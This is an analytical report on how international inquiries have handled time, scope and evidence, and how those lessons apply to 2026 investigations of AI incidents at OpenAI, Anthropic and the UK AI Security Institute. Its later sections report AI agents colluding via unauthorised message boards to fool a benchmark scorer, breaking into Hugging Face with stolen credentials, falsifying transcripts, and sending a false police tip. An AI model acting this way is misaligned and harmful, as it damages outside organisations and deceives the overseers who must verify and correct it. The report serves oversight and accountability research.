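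That record is consistent with the idea that states settle disputes because they could otherwise face a stronger procedure, but it doesn't prove it. Governments that had simply fallen behind on their paperwork might have accepted help even if challenge inspections had never existed. In the more serious cases, the possibility of a challenge inspection seems to have had little effect. The American accusations against Iran remained unresolved, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) recounts that when the United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria in April 2018, a leading disarmament specialist asked why a government with such specific intelligence had not requested an inspection first.

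Four kinds of evidence could help to separate a useful threat from an irrelevant procedure:

- **Private records.** Diplomatic files might show that a government threatened to request an inquiry and that the other side then made a concession. A few well-documented cases would be more persuasive than any count of formal requests.
- **Behaviour before and after a declaration.** If the procedure deters violations, a state's conduct towards other declaring states should improve when it joins and worsen when it leaves. A simple comparison of members with non-members would mislead, because peaceful states are more likely to declare.
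- **What happens to allegations.** Settlement should leave agreed explanations, repairs or compensation. If accusations simply continue for years, the procedure probably isn't producing settlements.
- **Preparation.** Governments that take a possible inquiry seriously should keep records, train staff and plan how to protect secrets.

The last test gives some support to the defenders of challenge inspections. Governments held practice inspections, and British officials used theirs to work out how to admit inspectors while protecting sensitive information. The US Congress sought a right to refuse inspections, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought nobody would ever request one. This shows that some states found the threat of inspection credible, but not that the threat prevented violations, because the governments that prepared may not be the ones most tempted to cheat.

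There is much less reason to think that Article 90 works this way. A government can ignore an offer from the Commission with few consequences, and no government has ever had to face a formal request. The Commission may have come closest to having influence without a formal case in Colombia, where the government and the ELN guerrillas neared an agreement that would have given it a role, before a new president took a different approach. Even there, the Commission appealed as a neutral outsider that might help to build trust, and neither side was using the threat of an inquiry to make the other settle.

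### Replies to Condorelli

Condorelli thought the Commission could still be useful. He wanted it to seek work by writing to governments and asking international organisations to recommend its services. He suggested that the UN could use it to investigate alleged violations by UN peacekeepers, so that the UN would not have to judge itself, and that the Security Council could order states to accept an inquiry. He concluded that the Commission's future depended on the international community using it collectively, instead of waiting for two enemies to agree to an inquiry.

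Azzarello and Niederhauser were more hopeful after the investigation in eastern Ukraine. They called it a first step in the right direction but found it striking that no state had initiated it. Schmadl still considers consent the Commission's greatest challenge. She suggests that consent may be easier to obtain for the Commission than for bodies with wider mandates, because it neither prosecutes anyone nor joins in public condemnation.

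Braverman goes further in her reply. She thinks good offices have largely solved the problem of consent. She is also more sceptical than Condorelli about collective inquiries. In her view, human rights bodies often lack expertise in the law of war, and the sides in a conflict can use these bodies' findings as propaganda.

Her criticism of the alternatives may be fair, but the Commission's two investigations support much of Condorelli's diagnosis. An international organisation requested the first, and the second went ahead after the government of a victim's country accepted the Commission's offer. Neither the organisation nor that government was a party to the fighting, and the investigations did not depend on the accused state's agreement. Both investigations bypassed the procedure that Condorelli criticised, but the UN has yet to give the Commission any of the roles he proposed.

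## How have ad hoc international inquiries performed?

The Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission had to agree terms after the event for both of its investigations. Most international inquiries also agree their terms afterwards, as did the one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, into the Hugging Face attack. According to *Navigating between principle and pragmatism* (Harwood, 2018), inquiries into atrocities can arise from an agreement between states, a treaty or an international organisation. The table compares inquiries into four conflicts. Syria has two rows because the same team investigated two very different attacks there. Days are counted from the event, or from the first day of the war for Gaza and Georgia.

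| Inquiry | Days to mandate | Days to public report | Who set the scope | Access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | 34 | 127 | Britain and Russia | Witnesses from both sides | Russia paid damages |
| Khan al-Asal, Syria, 2013 | 2 | 269 | UN Secretary-General | Damascus after 152 days, but never the site | Blame still disputed |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | 0 (team already there) | 26 | UN Secretary-General | First site after 5 days | Blame still disputed |
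| Gaza, 2008–2009 | 16 | 262 | UN Human Rights Council, then its president | Gaza but not Israel | Israel rejected the report but investigated its own forces |
| Georgia, 2008 | 117 | 419 | European Union | Both sides cooperated | Both sides claimed vindication |

### The Dogger Bank

On the night of 21–22 October 1904, a Russian fleet sailing to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank, a North Sea fishing ground. The Russians thought they were under attack from Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died, six were injured and one boat sank. With Britain and Russia close to war, both governments accepted France's suggestion of an inquiry, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*.

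The Hague Convention of 1899 provided for commissions of inquiry, but only to establish facts, and only in disputes that involved neither honour nor vital interests. Britain and Russia used this framework but went beyond its limits. The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904), signed on 25 November, also required the commission to decide who was responsible and how much blame they deserved. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied a senior naval officer, and the fifth member was an Austrian admiral, so the members knew about gunnery and night watches, as a panel of diplomats might not have.

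Both governments promised to help "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", which left each to decide how much help was possible. Admiral Rozhestvensky, who had commanded the fleet, was still on his way to the Far East. The commissioners had his written report and some officers he had left behind, but could not question him.

*Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905) encloses a translation of the five commissioners' findings. A majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was unjustifiable and that the admiral was responsible. The Russian commissioner disagreed and maintained that suspicious vessels had provoked the fire. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. They lacked evidence to explain why the ships had kept firing to port, and suspected that the Russians might have fired first at one of their own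 cruisers, the *Aurora*.

The commissioners ended their report by saying that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military qualities or his humanity. This fits poorly with the majority's view that he was responsible for unjustifiable fire, but all five had to sign the report, and the compliment may have made that easier for the Russian commissioner.

The commission's president read the report out in Paris on 26 February 1905, according to the Press Association's *Dogger Bank Outrage*, and Hansard (1905) records that the British government presented it to Parliament the next day. Russia accepted the decision and paid about $300,000, though perhaps not because of the findings. The Press Association's *North Sea Commission* reported in a cable of 14 February that Russia's agents were already offering to compensate the victims, while arguing that the admiral was not to blame. The inquiry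 probably helped most by giving both governments four months to calm down and a respectable way to settle.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. This power dates from a 1987 General Assembly resolution, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (UNODA). The Secretary-General does not need the Security Council's approval (PRIF, 2026), so no permanent member can veto an investigation.

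Syria made such a request on 20 March 2013. It said rebels had fired a rocket carrying poison at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, the day before. The Secretary-General created a mission on 21 March, but the team could not enter Syria for five months. Syria had asked for an inquiry into Khan al-Asal alone, but France and Britain had reported other attacks, and the UN insisted that it had to consider every credible allegation.

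The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) contains the team's final report, with a full chronology. The investigators assembled in The Hague on 2 April, and an advance party then waited five weeks in Cyprus for permission to enter. They reached Damascus 152 days after the attack and 138 days after assembling. Negotiations over access therefore caused almost all of the delay, and faster recruitment would have saved two weeks at most.

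By then much of the evidence was gone. Fighting kept the investigators away from Khan al-Asal, and they judged that samples from the site would have been almost worthless after six months. The Syrian government could not recover the blood samples it had taken. Russia offered test results showing sarin, a nerve agent, but the investigators couldn't verify who had handled the samples. They had to rely on hospital records and on witnesses the government brought to Damascus. They could not examine any munitions, but still concluded that chemical weapons had been used.

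On 21 August, three days after the team arrived, rockets hit Ghouta, an area on the edge of Damascus. The inspectors reached the first site on 26 August, during a daily five-hour ceasefire, despite sniper fire on their convoy. In only seven and a half hours at the sites over three days, they examined rockets, took 30 environmental samples and collected statements from more than fifty survivors and rescuers. They also took samples from 34 patients, and almost all the survivors they assessed had been exposed to sarin. The United Nations (2013) published the findings 26 days after the attack, reporting "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had contained sarin.

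The two investigations had the same leader, staff and methods, so comparing them gives some idea of how much early access helps. The comparison is imperfect because the Ghouta attack was far larger and left more evidence. The team was in Damascus when the rockets hit only because of the earlier allegations. Nobody had to choose investigators, write terms of reference or negotiate entry to the country, so for that one attack the ad hoc mission had the main practical advantage of a standing body.

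The mandate did not allow the inspectors to say who had fired the rockets. RFE/RL reported that Britain, France and the United States thought the findings left no doubt that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia disagreed. On 14 September, two days before the report was published, Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to eliminate its chemical weapons. The report therefore did not cause either step. The threat of American air strikes was probably more important.

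Reports of chlorine attacks followed in April 2014, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) created a Fact-Finding Mission within weeks. It too could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In August 2015 the Security Council therefore set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the perpetrators. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes that mandate as unique among the two organisations' investigations of chemical weapons use. The investigators eventually blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two.

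The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia has a veto there. Russia first blocked an extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more attempts in November, and the mandate expired.

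In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to let the organisation identify perpetrators. Russia opposed this but had no veto there. The team created for this built on the Fact-Finding Mission's results and had issued two reports by April 2021, according to Global Issues' *Work still remains on Syria chemical weapons destruction, Security Council hears* (2021). A permanent organisation thus took over work that a single government had been able to stop at the UN. However, no state ever used the OPCW's own procedure for challenge inspections.

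### The roster as a middle form

The Secretary-General's mechanism relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance, and has no permanent investigators. The Secretary-General can call on those nominees under guidelines that the General Assembly endorsed in 1990. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) counts 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories on the roster in July 2026. The qualified experts would go into the field, while the consultants would help plan and run an investigation.

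A prepared roster falls between a standing body and an ad hoc inquiry. The rules and a pool of candidates exist before an incident, and the team is chosen afterward. The Secretary-General can choose specialists to suit the allegation, and the UN doesn't have to pay hundreds of people between allegations. The roster cannot make a government admit investigators, so it would not have shortened the 138 days the team for Syria spent waiting.

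It is also unclear how quickly the people on the list could start work. UNODA has held seven basic training courses since 2022, and 16 experts attended the latest. If the others were about the same size, around 112 people have taken the course, or 17% of the qualified experts. Much of the training relies on voluntary contributions from a few governments, including Canada and the United Kingdom. UNODA asks members to update their details regularly because people change jobs or lose touch.

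The 2013 mission is only weak evidence that rosters work because, according to the UN's reports, experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization contributed to it. The OPCW already had trained inspectors, procedures for tracking samples and a network of approved laboratories, so the ad hoc mission could borrow much of what it needed from permanent organisations. Before Syria, the mechanism had last been used more than twenty years earlier, in Azerbaijan and Mozambique (UNODA, 2015). Biological weapons have no equivalent of the OPCW, so an investigation into their use would depend much more on the roster, which has not yet been tested in this way.

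### Gaza

The UN Human Rights Council voted for an inquiry into the Gaza war on 12 January 2009, six days before the fighting ended. In its resolution, the council condemned Israel's military operation and told the inquiry to investigate violations by Israel against Palestinians. The mandate did not cover the rockets that Palestinian groups had fired into Israel. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights commissioner, declined to lead the inquiry because she considered the resolution one-sided.

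Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who had been chief prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, accepted on 3 April, after the Council's president gave him broader terms covering all violations committed in connection with the war, whoever was responsible. Israel still refused to cooperate, and critics objected that the Council had never voted to amend its resolution. They also criticized the choice of Christine Chinkin, a British law professor, as one of the four members, because she had signed a public letter during the war calling Israel's operation aggression.

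Israel did not let the team in, so the members entered Gaza through Egypt. They investigated 36 incidents there, held public hearings and heard Israeli witnesses in Geneva. In September they reported that both Israel and Palestinian armed groups had committed war crimes. The broader terms therefore significantly affected the findings but did little to change Israel's view of the inquiry.

The greater difficulty was getting evidence. The investigators could visit bombed buildings and speak to survivors, but they could not question Israeli commanders or see their orders, even though some of their most serious findings concerned what those commanders had intended. In April 2011 Goldstone wrote in the *Washington Post* that the report would have been different if he had known what he had since learned. He cited later Israeli investigations, which he thought indicated that Israel had not deliberately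 targeted civilians as a matter of policy. The three other members publicly rejected his reassessment.

Israel's refusal weakened the findings and then gave Israel a reason to dispute them. But international pressure after the report probably contributed to Israel's examination of more than 400 allegations against its forces. Israel had begun some investigations before publication, and very few of the allegations led to convictions.

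### Georgia

Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war in August 2008, mostly over South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Each accused the other of starting it. The European Union had helped negotiate the ceasefire, and on 2 December it ordered an inquiry into the war, its first of this kind, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini. She recruited about thirty specialists in law, military affairs and history.

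The long delay made it harder to collect physical evidence but may have made the parties more willing to cooperate. The fighting had stopped, and the authorities in Tbilisi, Moscow and the breakaway regions all had something to gain from giving the inquiry their side. The EU's terms of reference covered the conduct of the war and also its origins, which an Article 90 inquiry could not have examined.

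Tagliavini's team concluded that the war began with Georgia's shelling of Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital, and that the shelling was not justified under international law. It also found that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence, and that South Ossetian forces had carried out ethnic cleansing of Georgians. The team did not find enough evidence for Georgia's claim that a large Russian force had invaded before the shelling, and it rejected Russia's allegation of genocide.

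Both governments quoted the findings that suited them, and the dispute over the territories remained unresolved. The inquiry did discredit several exaggerated claims among readers outside the two countries, including Russia's early figure of 2,000 civilian deaths in South Ossetia. Tagliavini's team warned that its factual work was not thorough enough for court proceedings, but the European Court of Human Rights drew on it in its 2021 ruling on the war.

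### Where the time went

Ad hoc inquiries lose time in several ways, and a permanent body would not help with all of them. In Georgia, the EU took 117 days to decide to hold an inquiry. A standing body could have started sooner, but only if it had the power to open a case itself or someone was willing to request an inquiry. In Gaza, 81 days passed between the Council's resolution and the announcement of Goldstone's team, partly because of the dispute over the mandate. Terms of reference fixed in advance and members already in office would have removed much of that delay. In Syria, the longest delay was over access, which only the government or the armed groups could grant.

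An ad hoc inquiry needs no prior treaty and its organisers are free to choose the terms, but they have to settle scope, membership and proof in the middle of the dispute. Britain and Russia could write a mandate that suited both of them, whereas the Human Rights Council wrote one that Israel was bound to reject. The 2013 inspectors in Syria avoided some of these arguments because their guidelines dated from long before the war.

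### Should the UN have a permanent investigative body?

The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, wants the UN to set up a standing investigative body instead of building a new team for every crisis. Opinio Juris' *Is It Time to Create a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism (SIIM)?* (2019) was an early statement of the idea. The Commission's *Options for the establishment of a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism (SIIM)* (2022) sets out the full proposal. The mechanism would have a core of investigators, analysts and lawyers, secure digital storage and experts in witness protection, and would hire language and country specialists as needed. It would run its own cases and lend staff and equipment to other UN inquiries.

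Supporters of a permanent body can point to much duplication among ad hoc inquiries. The Geneva Observer's *A follow-up* counted more than 15 separate UN units investigating violations in different countries, each of which has to recruit staff and build systems for handling evidence. The UN's mission on Libya could not begin investigating until nine months after its creation. Such mandates usually last twelve months, according to D'Alessandra's *UN Accountability Mandates in International Justice* (2023), so such a delay would use up three-quarters of a normal term. D'Alessandra, who favours a permanent body, argues that investigators need to start in the "golden hour", before evidence is lost or compromised.

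Even well-supported inquiries can start without enough staff. In 2022, the UN commission on Ukraine received a very broad mandate, which included collecting evidence for future trials, but the initial plan gave it only about 20 staff. Pablo de Greiff, one of its members, called the idea of seriously fulfilling the mandate "completely unrealistic". *Anchoring Accountability for Mass Atrocities* (2022), from the Oxford research institute ELAC, argues that the attention to Ukraine also exposed how unequally the world funds investigations. A permanent body could apply the same standards to conflicts that attract less interest.

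An inquiry that closes suddenly can also have little time to arrange for its evidence to be kept. This happened in October 2021, when the Human Rights Council unexpectedly voted against renewing its expert group on Yemen. A permanent archive could keep such evidence, along with witnesses' contact details and the conditions on which they agreed to share information.

To limit political control, the International Commission of Jurists would separate the decision to create a permanent investigative body from the decision to open a case. The Human Rights Council or the General Assembly would create the body, but an independent panel of experts could refer situations to it. Governments could also refer situations through the UN's political bodies. The panel is the more important part of the proposal, because without it the permanent staff might still have to wait for a majority of governments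 to agree on each investigation.

The International Commission of Jurists itself raises some of the objections to a permanent team. It wants ad hoc inquiries to continue for cases that do not need a criminal-style investigation, partly because new leaders and regional specialists protect the system from "capture" or "stagnation". A permanent team that deals with the same governments for years may become too cautious or too attached to its own methods. It might also duplicate work by the International Criminal Court or national prosecutors.

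A new institution would not remove some of the causes of delay. The Libya mission waited largely because a UN cash shortage led to a recruitment freeze. Staff already in post could have started work, but a permanent body that relied on the same budget would also have been short of money. Access would remain difficult, since D'Alessandra acknowledges that most of these investigations cannot reach the scene of the crime. Putting the work in one body would also give hostile governments a single budget to attack, although they would have to defend a cut that affected every investigation.

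A more modest alternative would be a permanent support service with no power to open cases. The UN human rights office already has a standing capacity to support inquiries and has helped with or fielded close to 50, according to a United Nations guide. Expanding that capacity would be simpler than creating a new institution, and would handle recruitment, storage and shared methods. But governments would still have to vote on every mandate, so a larger service would not prevent one-sided terms like those the Council first wrote for Gaza.

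For now, governments continue to create separate bodies. In October 2025 the Human Rights Council set up another investigative mechanism, this time for Afghanistan.

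## How have incidents at AI developers been investigated so far?

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was fast by the standards of international fact-finding. Three investigators agreed terms with OpenAI 18 days after the attack began and published their report 28 days later. Of the five ad hoc inquiries compared above, only the one into the Ghouta attack reported sooner. The investigators could move quickly because OpenAI, which held almost all the evidence, had invited them. OpenAI also had a large say in what they could investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe these terms and their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

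The attack grew out of a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that each work on a task alone) and told them to use one particular flaw in each target program. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. From 8 July about 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, began leaving each other messages in an internal system that OpenAI had not meant for communication, and worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. On 11 July about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and most cited getting information about the scorer as a reason in their recorded reasoning. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend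 to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The terms at OpenAI

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR. Wijk and colleagues note that Ryan Greenblatt, who took part as a METR contractor, is Redwood's chief scientist. The investigators agreed the terms on 29 July and planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in total, the last on 16 August.

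OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the internal system on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' remit did not cover whether a model had gained such access before 26 June, so they could not check OpenAI's reason for the starting date. Almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

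Within that period they could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, what reasoning they recorded, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on investigating such incidents.

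The agreement did not let the investigators examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or their continued break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans, and any attacks the agents made on other targets for reasons unconnected with Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its models had got into accounts on four other services and that it had found no evidence of broader effects there, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The inquiry provides no independent check on that statement.

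None of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff knew, when they knew it or what they did about it, which an inquiry into a disputed breach would usually have to establish first. The investigators' answers therefore neither support nor refute the California Attorney General's allegation about missed warning signs.

The investigators had good access to evidence on the questions they could ask. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data and several times received it.

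Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. This may have been a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the test with only solvable tasks, for example, which would have been the most direct way to find out how far the impossible tasks were to blame.

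OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the main terms of their work, but it had the right to redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places as a result.

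As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the company's models. It valued that use at about $400,000 in this case. This was a cost of the investigation, not income for the investigators, but they could not have handled so much material in six days without it.

### How four more days changed the findings

The planned two days would have produced a much weaker report. The table shows what the investigators had on each visit. They tested whether their set of transcripts was complete by taking random messages from the board and searching the set for the agents that wrote them.

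| Visit | Transcripts available | Messages traced to their authors | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | Not tested | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 3 of 15 concerning the attack | Main kinds of message and approximate times known, but most activity missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 of all kinds | Nearly complete for the period in scope |

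OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That was a sensible way to find relevant material, but it didn't show how much the search had missed. The investigators' test suggested that it had missed a lot, though three successes in fifteen messages would be consistent with the set containing anywhere from about 4% to 48% of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the share was roughly 30%.

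For the last visit, it used a simpler search, similar to one the investigators had proposed, that picked out every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed that agents in their set had written six more. With one message in the sample unaccounted for, the true share of messages written by agents in the set could still be as low as about 95%. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, so the investigators estimated their overall coverage at a little over 90%.

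The fuller evidence also changed the investigators' findings. They discovered only on the last visit that agents had falsified some of the records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The ones they found were all obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had found none of these entries. The investigators also learned that a label running through the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

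The agreement didn't entitle the investigators to these extra days. After the first visit, they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but offered to proceed without it if their report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because it expected collecting the data to take much longer. In their next draft, they warned that most of the relevant activity might be missing. Five days later, OpenAI sent the results of its own test and invited the investigators to examine a more complete set of data. The prospect of a published report with such a large gap may have persuaded the company to collect the data after all, although Wijk and colleagues don't say so.

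### Evidence that people cannot read

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word). Even if they averaged only a million tokens, one person reading at 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack.

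They were not very reliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In one incident they summarised, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

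Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in the AI agents' analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught any. They checked what they could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages in six days, and the investigators did not have time to use them all. Two of the twelve searches they ran across the full set of transcripts concerned the agents' joint projects and teamwork, and they read little of the analysis from either.

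There was also some doubt about whether the message board was intact. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw no successful attempt by agents to change the messages and little reason for one, so they thought important changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. Someone with authority to freeze the records on 13 July would have prevented this doubt, much as earlier access to Khan al-Asal would have given the UN's inspectors better samples.

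### Critics and defenders

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not a public release. He also pointed out that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that the investigators could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it.

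The complaint about redactions is compatible with the investigators' statement, at the front of the report, that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Such a statement is less reassuring when the inquiry is narrow, because it covers only information that matters to the investigators' conclusions. One of the gaps they mark is an explanation of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The investigators could reach their conclusions without it because their seven questions did not include how the behaviour arose, but anyone trying to prevent another attack would badly need that explanation.

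A more basic objection is that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI could have ended the arrangement after two days, and it can decide whom to invite after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages were affected.

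In the inquiry's defence, Wijk and colleagues argue that it was very valuable to bring in outside researchers early, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and considered the exercise an excellent precedent. They want companies to repeat the arrangement, so their account is probably somewhat generous. But OpenAI did give them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and helped to show that its first selection had been inadequate.

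The published findings also reflect poorly on OpenAI. Many agents recorded that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which had done so.

Without the inquiry, OpenAI's own account would probably have been the only one available in August. The inquiry was a large improvement on that, and its findings on the agents' behaviour deserve to be taken seriously. However, those findings are not a reason to trust the rest of OpenAI's account. The company published its own post-mortem on the same day, partly informed by the inquiry, but the investigators had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

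### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 30 July, a day after OpenAI agreed terms with the investigators, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular, an AI security company that was also conducting its own investigation.

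At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it was planning an independent review with METR. By then it had already drawn conclusions about the causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed a failure of operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. METR would therefore be reviewing a case on which the company had already taken a public position, though there is nothing improper in a company explaining its mistakes promptly.

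The agreement was in place by 9 September. It runs for an initial eight weeks, compared with the two days first planned at OpenAI, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, so it could look for a wider pattern, which it was not allowed to do at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic describes the access as wide-ranging, and on these points the terms are clearly better than OpenAI's.

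Anthropic found the first three incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. In August, before the inquiry had properly begun, staff assembling material for METR found a set of transcripts that this search had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

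Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". It is unclear whether anyone would have found the fourth without METR's request. As at OpenAI, the company's first selection of evidence was incomplete, and the gap was discovered because outsiders were going to examine the evidence.

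The words "similar or worse" did not rule out less serious cases, and in October Anthropic disclosed several. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article that draws on a Bloomberg report, describes two of them. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to send a false tip about a murder case, claiming to remember seeing a man who matched the description. In the other, Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's site. Anthropic considered these incidents less serious than the earlier ones and thought they had done minimal harm. It may be right, but this was again its own assessment, and police investigating a murder might have considered a false witness statement more serious.

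METR is not known to have published a report on the four incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November, unless the two sides extended the agreement. METR's October study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating concerned a different question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also concerned a different question, and relied solely on the company's internal risk report.

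It is also uncertain how freely METR will be able to publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but made no redactions. On 15 October the company announced a broader arrangement for embedded evaluators, under which METR can publish assessments of incidents without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact limited categories such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The agreement on the four incidents predates this arrangement by more than a month. If it follows the newer rules, METR will have far more freedom to publish than it had at OpenAI.

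### Inquiries by public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already had much of the evidence it needed about Claude Mythos 5's misbehaviour because it was running the trial in which the misbehaviour occurred. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this on 4 August.

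Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, alongside an independent report on AISI's website. AISI is independent of Anthropic but has an interest in this case, because it had deliberately given the model internet access. This was its normal practice in such tests at the time, but it no longer is. An inquiry into why the incident happened would have to examine AISI's decisions as well as the model's behaviour.

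Members of Congress wanted to know what OpenAI itself had done. House members asked for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and it supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. On 9 September Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter asking Altman to answer 16 questions and provide documents by 1 October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he also wanted records of the company's policies and procedures for handling rogue AI activity.

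His questions covered the subjects that the OpenAI inquiry had left out. He asked why the company had continued testing after seeing evidence of rogue activity. He also asked about every incident since OpenAI was founded in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

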